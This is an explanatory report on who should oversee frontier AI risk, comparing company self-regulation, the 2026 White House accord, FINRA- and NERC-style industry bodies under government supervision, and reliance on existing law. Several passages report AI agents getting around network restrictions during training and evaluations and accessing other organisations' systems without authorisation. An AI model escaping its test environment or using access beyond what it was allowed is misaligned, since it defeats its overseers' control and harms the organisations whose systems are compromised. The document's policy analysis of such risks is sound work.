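# Who Should Oversee AI Risk: Public Regulators, International Bodies, Companies or Security Agencies

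## What an overseer of AI risk does, and why the choice of overseer matters

Overseeing AI risk means setting safety rules for the companies that build AI, checking whether they follow the rules, and acting when they do not. The current debate mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States. People disagree about who should oversee these companies. Some would leave the task to the companies and the courts. Others want an industry body supervised by the government, private inspectors licensed by the government, a public agency like the one that certifies aircraft, the security services, or an international institution.

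The choice of overseer matters because the candidates differ in what they know and what they stand to lose. A developer understands its own model better than any outsider does, but it loses revenue if it holds the model back. A public agency has no revenue at stake, but it may have no staff who can interpret the test results. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that building, checking and stopping models are now split among different groups, with no structure to connect them. Companies build the models and decide what to do with them. Outside evaluators can examine a model and raise an alarm, but they cannot stop it. A government's rules apply only within its borders.

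### Which models and which risks

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, define frontier models as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They include "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous. They concede that the definition is too loose for a statute.

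Legislators have mostly decided which AI models to regulate by counting the arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training, a rough measure of a model's scale. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Under *Article 51*, published by the European Commission, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore exceed the EU threshold but not California's.

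Computation is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it is crude, because better algorithms and data can produce the same abilities with less computation. To allow for this, the Commission can change its threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposes using scores on a regularly updated set of tests instead. Test scores are closer to what regulators care about, but they aren't available until the model exists.

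As for the dangers, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, names four that a testing law should cover:

- help with biological weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set;
- automated AI research, which could speed up the other three.

Loss of control is the least familiar of these. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an example from 2026, in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and tests between May and July. The agents compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face, without a human directing the individual steps.

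California's law is meant to prevent any single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts even if no AI incident has reached that scale, which explains much of the difficulty. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Several companies faced a version of this dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards.

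Jobs, privacy and copyright raise separate questions of oversight, and most designs for an overseer of frontier AI leave them out. A copyright court or a data-protection authority does not need a laboratory that can test what information a model can provide about pathogens. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, however, doubt in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the public would trust a body that measures only the risks that companies and security agencies fear.

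### The five jobs of an overseer

Anderljung and colleagues divide frontier regulation into three building blocks: setting standards, giving regulators a view into development, and securing compliance. Compliance covers a good deal, since the power to hold back a model is quite different from the power to fine a company afterwards. A finer division gives five jobs:

- Setting standards: deciding which dangers developers must test for and what result is unacceptable.
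- Gaining access and testing: getting hold of the model, the records and the staff, and running or checking the tests.
- Deciding on release: saying whether the model may go out, and with what safeguards.
- Punishing breaches: imposing fines, suspensions or other sanctions on a developer that broke the rules.
- Answering to the public: publishing findings, and explaining decisions to legislators, courts and citizens.

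One body can hold all five, but usually several share them. The table compares California's law with the regime for US securities brokers, which several AI proposals take as their model. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the industry funds, oversees brokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how the two divide the work. According to the bill tracker GovBuddy, the Attorney General enforces California's law.

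| Job | Frontier AI in California | Securities brokers in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | The legislature lists topics; each large developer writes its own safety framework | FINRA writes rules; the SEC approves or modifies them |
| Access and testing | Developers assess their own models and report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | FINRA monitors and examines its members |
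| Deciding on release | The developer | No direct equivalent; FINRA membership is a condition of trading |
| Punishing breaches | The Attorney General enforces civil penalties | FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently bar a member |
| Answering to the public | Developers publish frameworks and model reports; the state issues a yearly summary of incidents from 2027 | The public comments on rules; federal courts hear final appeals |

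California's law requires a developer to publish its framework and comply with it. But the developer also writes the framework and judges the results, and no outside body decides whether a model can be released.

Older industries divide the work in many ways. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, by who designs each audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Governments tended to take a larger part where the potential harm to outsiders was great, the risks uncertain, the information sensitive and the checking expensive. Stein and colleagues therefore argue that public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical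 tests of AI models, especially tests that require a look inside the model. Private firms under public oversight could review a company's management and security. The study records who does what but doesn't measure which arrangements work best.

Splitting the jobs also limits the enforcer to a standard that someone else wrote. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act, which combines industry-led standards with public enforcement, leaves developers considerable discretion over what their obligations mean in practice. Not every task of an existing overseer belongs on the list, either. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets safeguard standards and inspects nuclear sites, but it also promotes nuclear research and shares its benefits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency with the same three tasks, so one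 institution would both promote and inspect the technology.

### The design choices that recur

Two overseers with the same formal duties can behave quite differently, depending largely on who appoints them, who funds them, what they may see, whether they can block a release, and who hears appeals.

An overseer's independence can depend on who funds it as well as who appoints its directors. The SEC currently requires that a majority of FINRA's directors be independent of the industry, yet FINRA's entire $1.3 billion budget comes from industry fees. Thomas sees fees as an advantage for an AI body because they would let it pay market salaries without waiting for Congress to appropriate funds. Nguyen and colleagues are more worried, and compare the arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. They propose letting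 AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of defining what "safe" means.

What the overseer is allowed to see is probably the most practical of the five. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies now grant evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Such an evaluator can study only what the company chooses to show. But a body that can examine every unreleased model becomes an obvious target for spies, and it may discover things it cannot safely publish. Someone then has to decide which findings go to the public, which to the developer alone and which to officials with security clearance.

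The heads of three leading companies have taken different positions on the power to block a release. Amodei wants government to be able to block or reverse a release that fails outside testing. Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews up to 30 days before release, then require models to pass before they enter the US market once the tests have proved reliable. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a US-led international forum. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules, which would give it leverage over those that want access.

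The right to appeal an overseer's decisions deserves more attention than it gets. A broker who disputes a FINRA decision can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Amodei asks for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and a right of appeal could help provide them. Appeals would also need to be fast, because a model may be obsolete by the time its developer wins a two-year appeal to release it.

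### Why AI companies are hard to oversee

Any overseer starts with less information than the company it oversees, a gap that economists call information asymmetry. In the OpenAI incident, engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A regulator without access to the company's records could hardly have recognised it sooner. Thomas adds that much of the relevant knowledge is either a trade secret or in employees' heads, and that government pay rules make such people hard to hire.

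The information also goes out of date. Technology tends to change faster than the rules made for it, which is known as the pacing problem. In Thomas's example, a framework written for OpenAI's GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points to the same mismatch in technical standards, which committees revise over years while AI capabilities change within months. Finance partly addresses this by letting FINRA's minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, after which the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

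A regulator that needs knowledge quickly will usually ask the companies' employees, because they have it. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour the interests of those it regulates. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers AI especially prone to capture because innovation is fast, the industry holds most of the information and a few firms hold most of the resources. One example would be a certification process so elaborate that only the largest developers could afford the lawyers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that critics fear the companies' own proposals would lead to something similar. Thomas thinks the danger is smaller than it looks, since frontier models already cost billions of dollars and compliance would add little. That may be true for firms already at the frontier, but it is less reassuring for a small firm trying to get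 there.

Competition creates a separate problem, which would remain even if every company were honest and well informed. It is a collective action problem, in which each company would prefer that all show restraint but none wants to be the only one. Anthropic gave this reason when it dropped a safety guarantee for new models in early 2026, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, a company can slow only itself. An outside rule that binds every developer at once would remove the disadvantage of showing restraint alone, at least within the territory where it applies.

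An overseer can act before harm occurs or after it. A rule applied beforehand might require a developer to test a model for biological risks and withhold it if it fails. Under liability, a court orders the developer to compensate people its model has injured. Officials then don't have to predict which precautions are worthwhile, and the prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to take care. Thomas objects that this incentive is weakest for the largest disasters. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond that point, and no payment reverses mass deaths. However, Amodei, who now favours binding rules, thought in 2023 and 2024 that early legislation could impose pointless requirements while missing the most serious dangers.

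### From voluntary commitments to the White House accord

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and that November governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois later enacted their own laws. Amodei published his proposal in June 2026, and Altman and Hassabis published theirs in July, during weeks when the US government twice intervened in model releases. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. In early December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors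 by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

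## The case for leaving safety to companies and existing law

People who think frontier AI needs no new overseer take one of two positions. The Trump administration says it prefers to trust developers to control their own models. Others put no special trust in developers, but expect courts, existing agencies and ordinary defences such as better cybersecurity to deal with the harms.

### Company knowledge and speed

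A developer's engineers chose the training data, saw the model fail in internal tests, and can rewrite a test within days if it measures the wrong thing. To change a test written into a regulation, a US agency usually has to propose the change, take public comments and publish a new rule. Government expertise is also limited at present. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out the president's AI action plan. Congress could close that gap for a small fraction of what one frontier model costs, so the gap is a stronger argument against relying on public testing today than against public testing in future.

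Companies can also halt a release quickly when they want to. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But the next day brought a report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (New York Times, cited in Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

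Supporters of self-regulation reply that developers answer to customers, insurers, courts and investors. A bank will not connect its systems to a model that might leak account data. An insurer can raise its premium or refuse cover, and a court can award damages to people the product injures. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would delay its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Yet Basu notes that Anthropic also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in the prospectus. Shareholders can lose only what they put in, so a share price may stay high even when a disaster would cost everyone else far more.

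Legislators may also set a test before anyone understands the danger. Developers then have to keep passing it after it has stopped being useful, and customers wait longer for products that might have helped them. The computation thresholds in current laws are already becoming outdated. Letting an agency update them helps, but someone still has to notice when they need updating.

An essay in City Journal, a magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, argues that self-regulation offers "the best prospect for sensible measures". It compares today's anxiety about AI to an 1881 complaint in The Atlantic that the railroads had outgrown the government. Self-regulation did not settle the railroad question, and six years later Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the industry. But the Commission itself later became a textbook example of regulatory capture.

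### The administration's version

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, told an interviewer in September 2026 that it is up to developers to ensure the technology is safe. He thought public fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). In a social media post quoted by the law firm Haug Partners, the White House denied that it was overseeing all new models and said such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

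That post concerned an executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to certain models for 30 days before release. Haug Partners adds that the president may lack the power to require this without new legislation, so the voluntary approach could be partly a legal necessity. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the administration's reluctance goes beyond legal limits. The White House had postponed an earlier draft order, even though that draft was also voluntary and explicitly ruled out a licensing regime. The article concludes that voluntary measures are the most this administration will adopt in frontier AI policy, where others might have treated them as a starting point.

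The Trump administration supports some AI legislation. According to *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, five of the seven pillars in its framework for Congress call for new federal action, on subjects such as child safety, AI-enabled fraud and energy infrastructure. The deregulatory part is limited to the development of frontier models.

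Even there, the government has departed from the stated preference. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls in response to concerns about the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models, according to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026). BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for other industries, also distinguishes voluntary government review from industry self-regulation, because the word "voluntary" tends to obscure the difference. In a voluntary review, a company lets officials look at its model. Under self-regulation, companies hold themselves and one another to a standard, and officials may never see the model.

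### Existing law instead of a new regulator

The best-known argument that AI needs no special regime comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI, like electricity, brings benefits and harms as people put it to use, and that this takes decades because organisations change slowly. Institutions therefore have time to adapt.

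Second, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for placing defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the difference lies in how the user then uses the email. An email filter is better placed to catch the fraud. The equivalent in biology would be to screen orders for synthetic DNA, whether or not AI helped to design them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policy should build resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted developers, because a flaw in one of those models would then affect everyone who depends on it.

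Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing and other attempts to control who may build advanced models. But they want transparency requirements and more technical expertise inside government, so their position is quite different from trusting the companies.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that officials should use the powers they already have, including product recalls, consumer-protection law and civil-rights law, and write new rules only where a real gap appears. In April 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Justice Department's civil rights division and two other US agencies jointly declared that their existing authority covers automated systems.

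Self-driving cars show how this approach can work and where it falls short. In October 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. A sector agency had removed an unsafe operator without a general AI regulator, but only because California already had rules for driverless cars and required a permit. No US agency issues a similar permit for a general-purpose model, which may be used in medicine, banking and software at once. A medical regulator can reject a diagnostic product built on the model, but it has no authority over the same model's answers to questions about pathogens.

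The argument from slow adoption is also less convincing for harm that occurs before a product reaches customers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists incidents at three companies in which models got beyond their test environments. Anthropic alone reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during evaluations and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Slow adoption by customers could not have prevented these. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that better security at the affected organisations might have, and that computer-misuse law already applies. So the disagreement is largely about speed and scale. Courts and agencies can learn from early harms if the worst ones build up gradually, but not if the first serious incident is a catastrophe.

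### How self-regulation works

The central document in a company's self-regulation is its safety framework, a published policy on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The details differ, but the process usually runs as follows:

1. The company names the capabilities it fears, such as help with biological weapons, and sets a threshold for each.
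2. Staff test the model during and after training to see whether it is near a threshold.
3. An internal safety team reviews the results and recommends safeguards, such as blocking certain requests or tightening security around the model.
4. Senior executives decide whether to release it.
5. A committee of the board may review the decision.

Review by a company's board can have some force. OpenAI said in September 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay a release until the company had addressed the committee's concerns. Directors have access that no outside regulator currently has, and they can ask for test results before a launch rather than after an accident. But directors owe duties to the company, and the company can rewrite its thresholds, as Anthropic did when it dropped a safety guarantee in early 2026.

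A second layer of self-regulation works between companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes common methods for testing models and supports outside safety research. In 2025 its members also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which is useful because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards will often defeat another's. But the Forum doesn't license or fine its members, and developers can choose not to join, whereas US securities brokers must belong to FINRA, their industry's self-regulatory body.

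### The White House accord

The most ambitious attempt at self-regulation so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Trump and six company leaders signed it on 29 September 2026: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

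The one-page text, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). In it, the companies commit to four layers of controls and audits. They set no dates in September, but on 3 December they met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed to the deadlines reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and by Stan.

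| Layer | What each company commits to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and prevent unintended hacking | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
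| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They said "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they would follow the steps either way. The accord contains no penalty for a company that fails to follow them, and it gives no one outside the company a say over whether a model is released.

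Oddly, each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards need to exist. More importantly, the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides how they should operate. If a developer set the threshold of its alarm for hacking so high that only the most blatant attempts triggered it, an auditor could confirm that the alarm worked as designed even though the public was poorly protected. The findings go to the board committee, and nothing in the four layers requires the company to publish them.

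### Whether companies can police each other

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who now writes for the Brookings Institution, makes a similar criticism in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026). He objects that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The way the accord was drafted supports his objection, since Zuckerberg said that the company leaders drew up the list of principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). In *The empty national AI policy framework*, an essay on the administration's plans for legislation, Wheeler argues that "power does not regulate itself" and asks whether AI's rules will be written by the people who hold power over it or by democratic institutions.

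The administration defends the accord by pointing to the expectations it sets and the companies' self-interest. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of standards that "sets forth expectations" for the industry. Trump called it "morally binding", told reporters that "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake", and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

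Self-interest is a reasonable safeguard where failures are visible and customers can trace them to one developer, but it is weaker where damage could exceed everything the company owns. Rivals have a motive to expose one another's failures, but the accord gives them no right to inspect one another's models or impose sanctions. They would have to rely on leaks, public incidents and whatever competitors choose to disclose at the regular meetings.

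Outside experts are divided along similar lines. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the accord aims to balance regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start" and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

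Some signatories had carried out parts of the accord before they signed it, so its immediate effect may be greatest at companies that had done less. Existing law could also give the accord more force than its text does. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices and has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. A company that announced an external audit and never held one might face the same charge. Proving that a company had broken its own unpublished "minimum standards" would be much harder. California's Attorney General could also enforce a company's commitments under the accord if the company wrote them into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53.

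## The case for an industry body under government supervision

Under the White House accord, each company enforces its own promises. A supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) would draw on the same expertise but take the final decision away from the individual company. An SRO is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry. A supervising government agency approves or rejects the rules and can step in when the SRO fails to act. Congress has set up SROs for securities brokers, futures traders, the electricity grid and horse racing. In mid-2026 Google, the head of Google's AI laboratory and the US Treasury Secretary each proposed or helped develop a version for frontier AI.

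### How FINRA and NERC work

FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for US securities brokers, gets its power from compulsory membership. Thomas explains that a brokerage cannot trade without joining and has no rival body to turn to, so expulsion usually puts it out of business. More than 3,000 member firms fund FINRA, and its budget is almost as large as the SEC's.

FINRA's staff draft a rule with advice from member firms. If the change is substantial, the public can comment on it and the SEC decides whether to approve it, often within a few months. Examiners inspect firms' records and refer suspected violations to enforcement staff. Most firms accused of violations settle. A firm that contests the charge gets a hearing and can appeal if it loses.

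The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the companies that run the power grid, including rules on how far they must keep trees from transmission lines. It began in 1968 as a voluntary council. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, and the failure spread, cutting power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada. Two years later, Congress made reliability standards compulsory, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

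FERC has less power over NERC's rules than the SEC has over FINRA's. The SEC can rewrite a FINRA rule, while FERC can only approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to propose one on a particular matter. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, points out that FERC cannot impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate, so an industry that wanted to delay a rule could keep sending weak drafts. He would let the government agency supervising an AI industry body demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body's response fell short. He thinks that without that threat, the companies' best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop.

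### FINRA's record

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, partly because of a pricing scandal on the Nasdaq market. In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers in many large stocks almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, should have stopped this. The SEC afterwards required more varied boards, including seats for the public.

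FINRA examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage but did not uncover his fraud, which collapsed in 2008. FINRA later created an office for whistleblowers. The SEC also missed the fraud, despite several detailed tips, so the case is weak evidence that a public agency would have done better.

Critics now mostly complain that FINRA is too lenient. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, has said that some larger firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than compliance. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, studied FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA restricted no firms in the first year, although SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

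Thomas answers that the SEC has repeatedly compared SROs with other designs and concluded that their expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC has an interest in this conclusion, because without FINRA it would have to examine thousands of brokers itself. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, is less favourable to SROs, arguing from the experience of finance that they can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

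### The versions for AI

Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, published his first design in April 2026. He wanted the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to become the self-regulatory organization (SRO), with a board seat for each member firm and funding from developers' fees. By July he had changed his mind on several points. Members would elect the industry's governors together, because a seat for every firm would make the board too large and let single firms push rules that hurt their rivals. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the SRO instead of developers' fees.

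Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which links to the April article, proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Three weeks later, on 14 July, Hassabis published his own essay on a standards body. He told Axios that he wanted the body operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

| | Thomas (July) | Google | Hassabis | Treasury plan |
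|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who falls under it | Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, until a capability test is ready | The same threshold at first, then a capability test | Developers whose models reach set scores on regularly updated tests | Not public |
| Supervisor | A new agency built from part of CAISI | Possibly Commerce, Treasury or Energy | The federal government, with no agency named | SEC |
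| Board | Independent governors outnumber industry by two or three | A mix of independent and industry directors | Independent majority, including leading scientists | Not public |
| Funding | Levy on computing providers | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear |
| Before release | Pass the SRO's safety tests | Attest that the company followed its own safety framework; outside audits of the model may come later | Voluntary review up to 30 days before; later, a required pass | Unclear |

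The designs differ most in what happens before a release. In the first stage of Google's plan, professional auditors would check once a year whether a developer had followed its own framework. The developer could fix problems before the auditors finalised their report, which would go confidentially to the FARO. Google's announcement of the plan, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls these audits "voluntary". This arrangement is quite close to the White House accord, except that an outside body would see the results.

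Hassabis would have the standards body and federal laboratories test the models. The body would eventually write secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the dangers grew serious enough. Kahn reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews but wants a precise roadmap to compulsory ones. Hassabis says only that reviews could become compulsory once the tests prove "effective and robust", without specifying who would decide this.

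Only Thomas would require models to pass before a company uses them internally. This matters because several of the 2026 incidents happened during training or testing, before release.

### What became of the Treasury plan

According to Mueller's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became more active in AI policy after banks warned that advanced models could expose critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems. Bloomberg reported in mid-July that he had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator under the SEC, with standards that Wall Street and Silicon Valley would help set. The story, which also ran in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), relied on unnamed sources, who said that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing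 the plan and that Trump had not yet seen it.

The choice of the SEC was debatable. Kahn describes it as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to oversee SROs, but FERC also has that authority over NERC. Thomas thinks the SEC has unmatched experience with SROs but lacks the technical staff and secure facilities to judge cyber and biological threats.

The White House was reportedly still reviewing the plan on 18 August, according to *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) described it as under consideration on 3 September. After the voluntary accord of 29 September, Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the US would "stick to a self-regulatory framework".

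The administration has not announced a decision on the plan. Its AI task force has until about the end of January 2027, 120 days in all, to make recommendations. Scott Kupor, one of the vice chairs, suggested that it might divide AI regulation among several agencies, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. He and other officials also believe that outside audits and reports to company boards carry consequences under securities law comparable to those of traditional oversight. That may be true for a director who ignores an auditor's warning, but securities law mainly protects investors, and the people harmed by a dangerous model may not own shares.

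A full self-regulatory organization would need Congress to make membership compulsory and its rules binding. It would also need an exemption from antitrust law, because competitors who agree to delay their products risk a lawsuit, even if safety is the reason. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article on AI self-regulation, treats antitrust law as the main legal limit on such bodies. Thomas suggests a partial start without new legislation. The president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement with antitrust protection, and federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that follow it.

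### A disputed biological test

Suppose Congress has adopted Thomas's design, and a new model scores above the SRO's threshold on a test of knowledge useful for making pathogens. The developer must now put the model through a longer set of tests before releasing it. The SRO's examiners, who work separately from the staff who design the tests, conclude that users can get around the model's safeguards. The developer contests the finding, saying that the test rewards textbook knowledge and that the model's filters block the few answers that matter.

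The two sides first try to settle. The developer might add another filter and repeat the tests, or offer the model only to vetted laboratories. Thomas expects formal hearings to be rare. If this case reaches a hearing and the developer loses, it can appeal to the SRO's board. Some industry governors may come from rivals that would gain from a delay, which is one reason to have an independent majority. The next appeal goes to the supervisor, whose own technical staff could repeat the disputed tests. The developer can then go to a federal court, where the judges would probably consider whether the supervisor had followed its procedures and had reasonable grounds, without reassessing the biology.

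The model stays off the market throughout, so delay hurts the developer. If the examiners found the same flaw after release, delay would leave the public exposed to it. The SRO could then order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the supervisor would usually handle suspensions and large fines. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that Congress set fixed deadlines for review and decide in advance whether a developer may deploy a disputed model with interim safeguards.

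### Independence, secrecy and measurement

Nguyen and colleagues consider a body like FINRA a reasonable answer, but list five unresolved questions: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

They doubt that a public majority on the board is enough to keep the body independent. Public members' conflicts of interest can change over time and move the board away from public priorities, a problem known as "composition drift". They would separate three functions from the start: providing shared testing tools, defining "safe", and carrying out evaluations. Industry could fund the tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks, but not the definition. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations, possibly RAND, which has experience with classified research, paired with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a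 civil-rights group.

Thomas relies more on appointments. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents, and the supervisor could veto the choice. His levy is meant to dilute any single developer's influence over the budget. But three of the largest sellers of computing power, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also build AI models and own stakes in other developers. A levy fixed within statutory limits would stop these three companies from threatening to withhold money, but it still wouldn't provide the neutral funding that Nguyen and colleagues want for standards.

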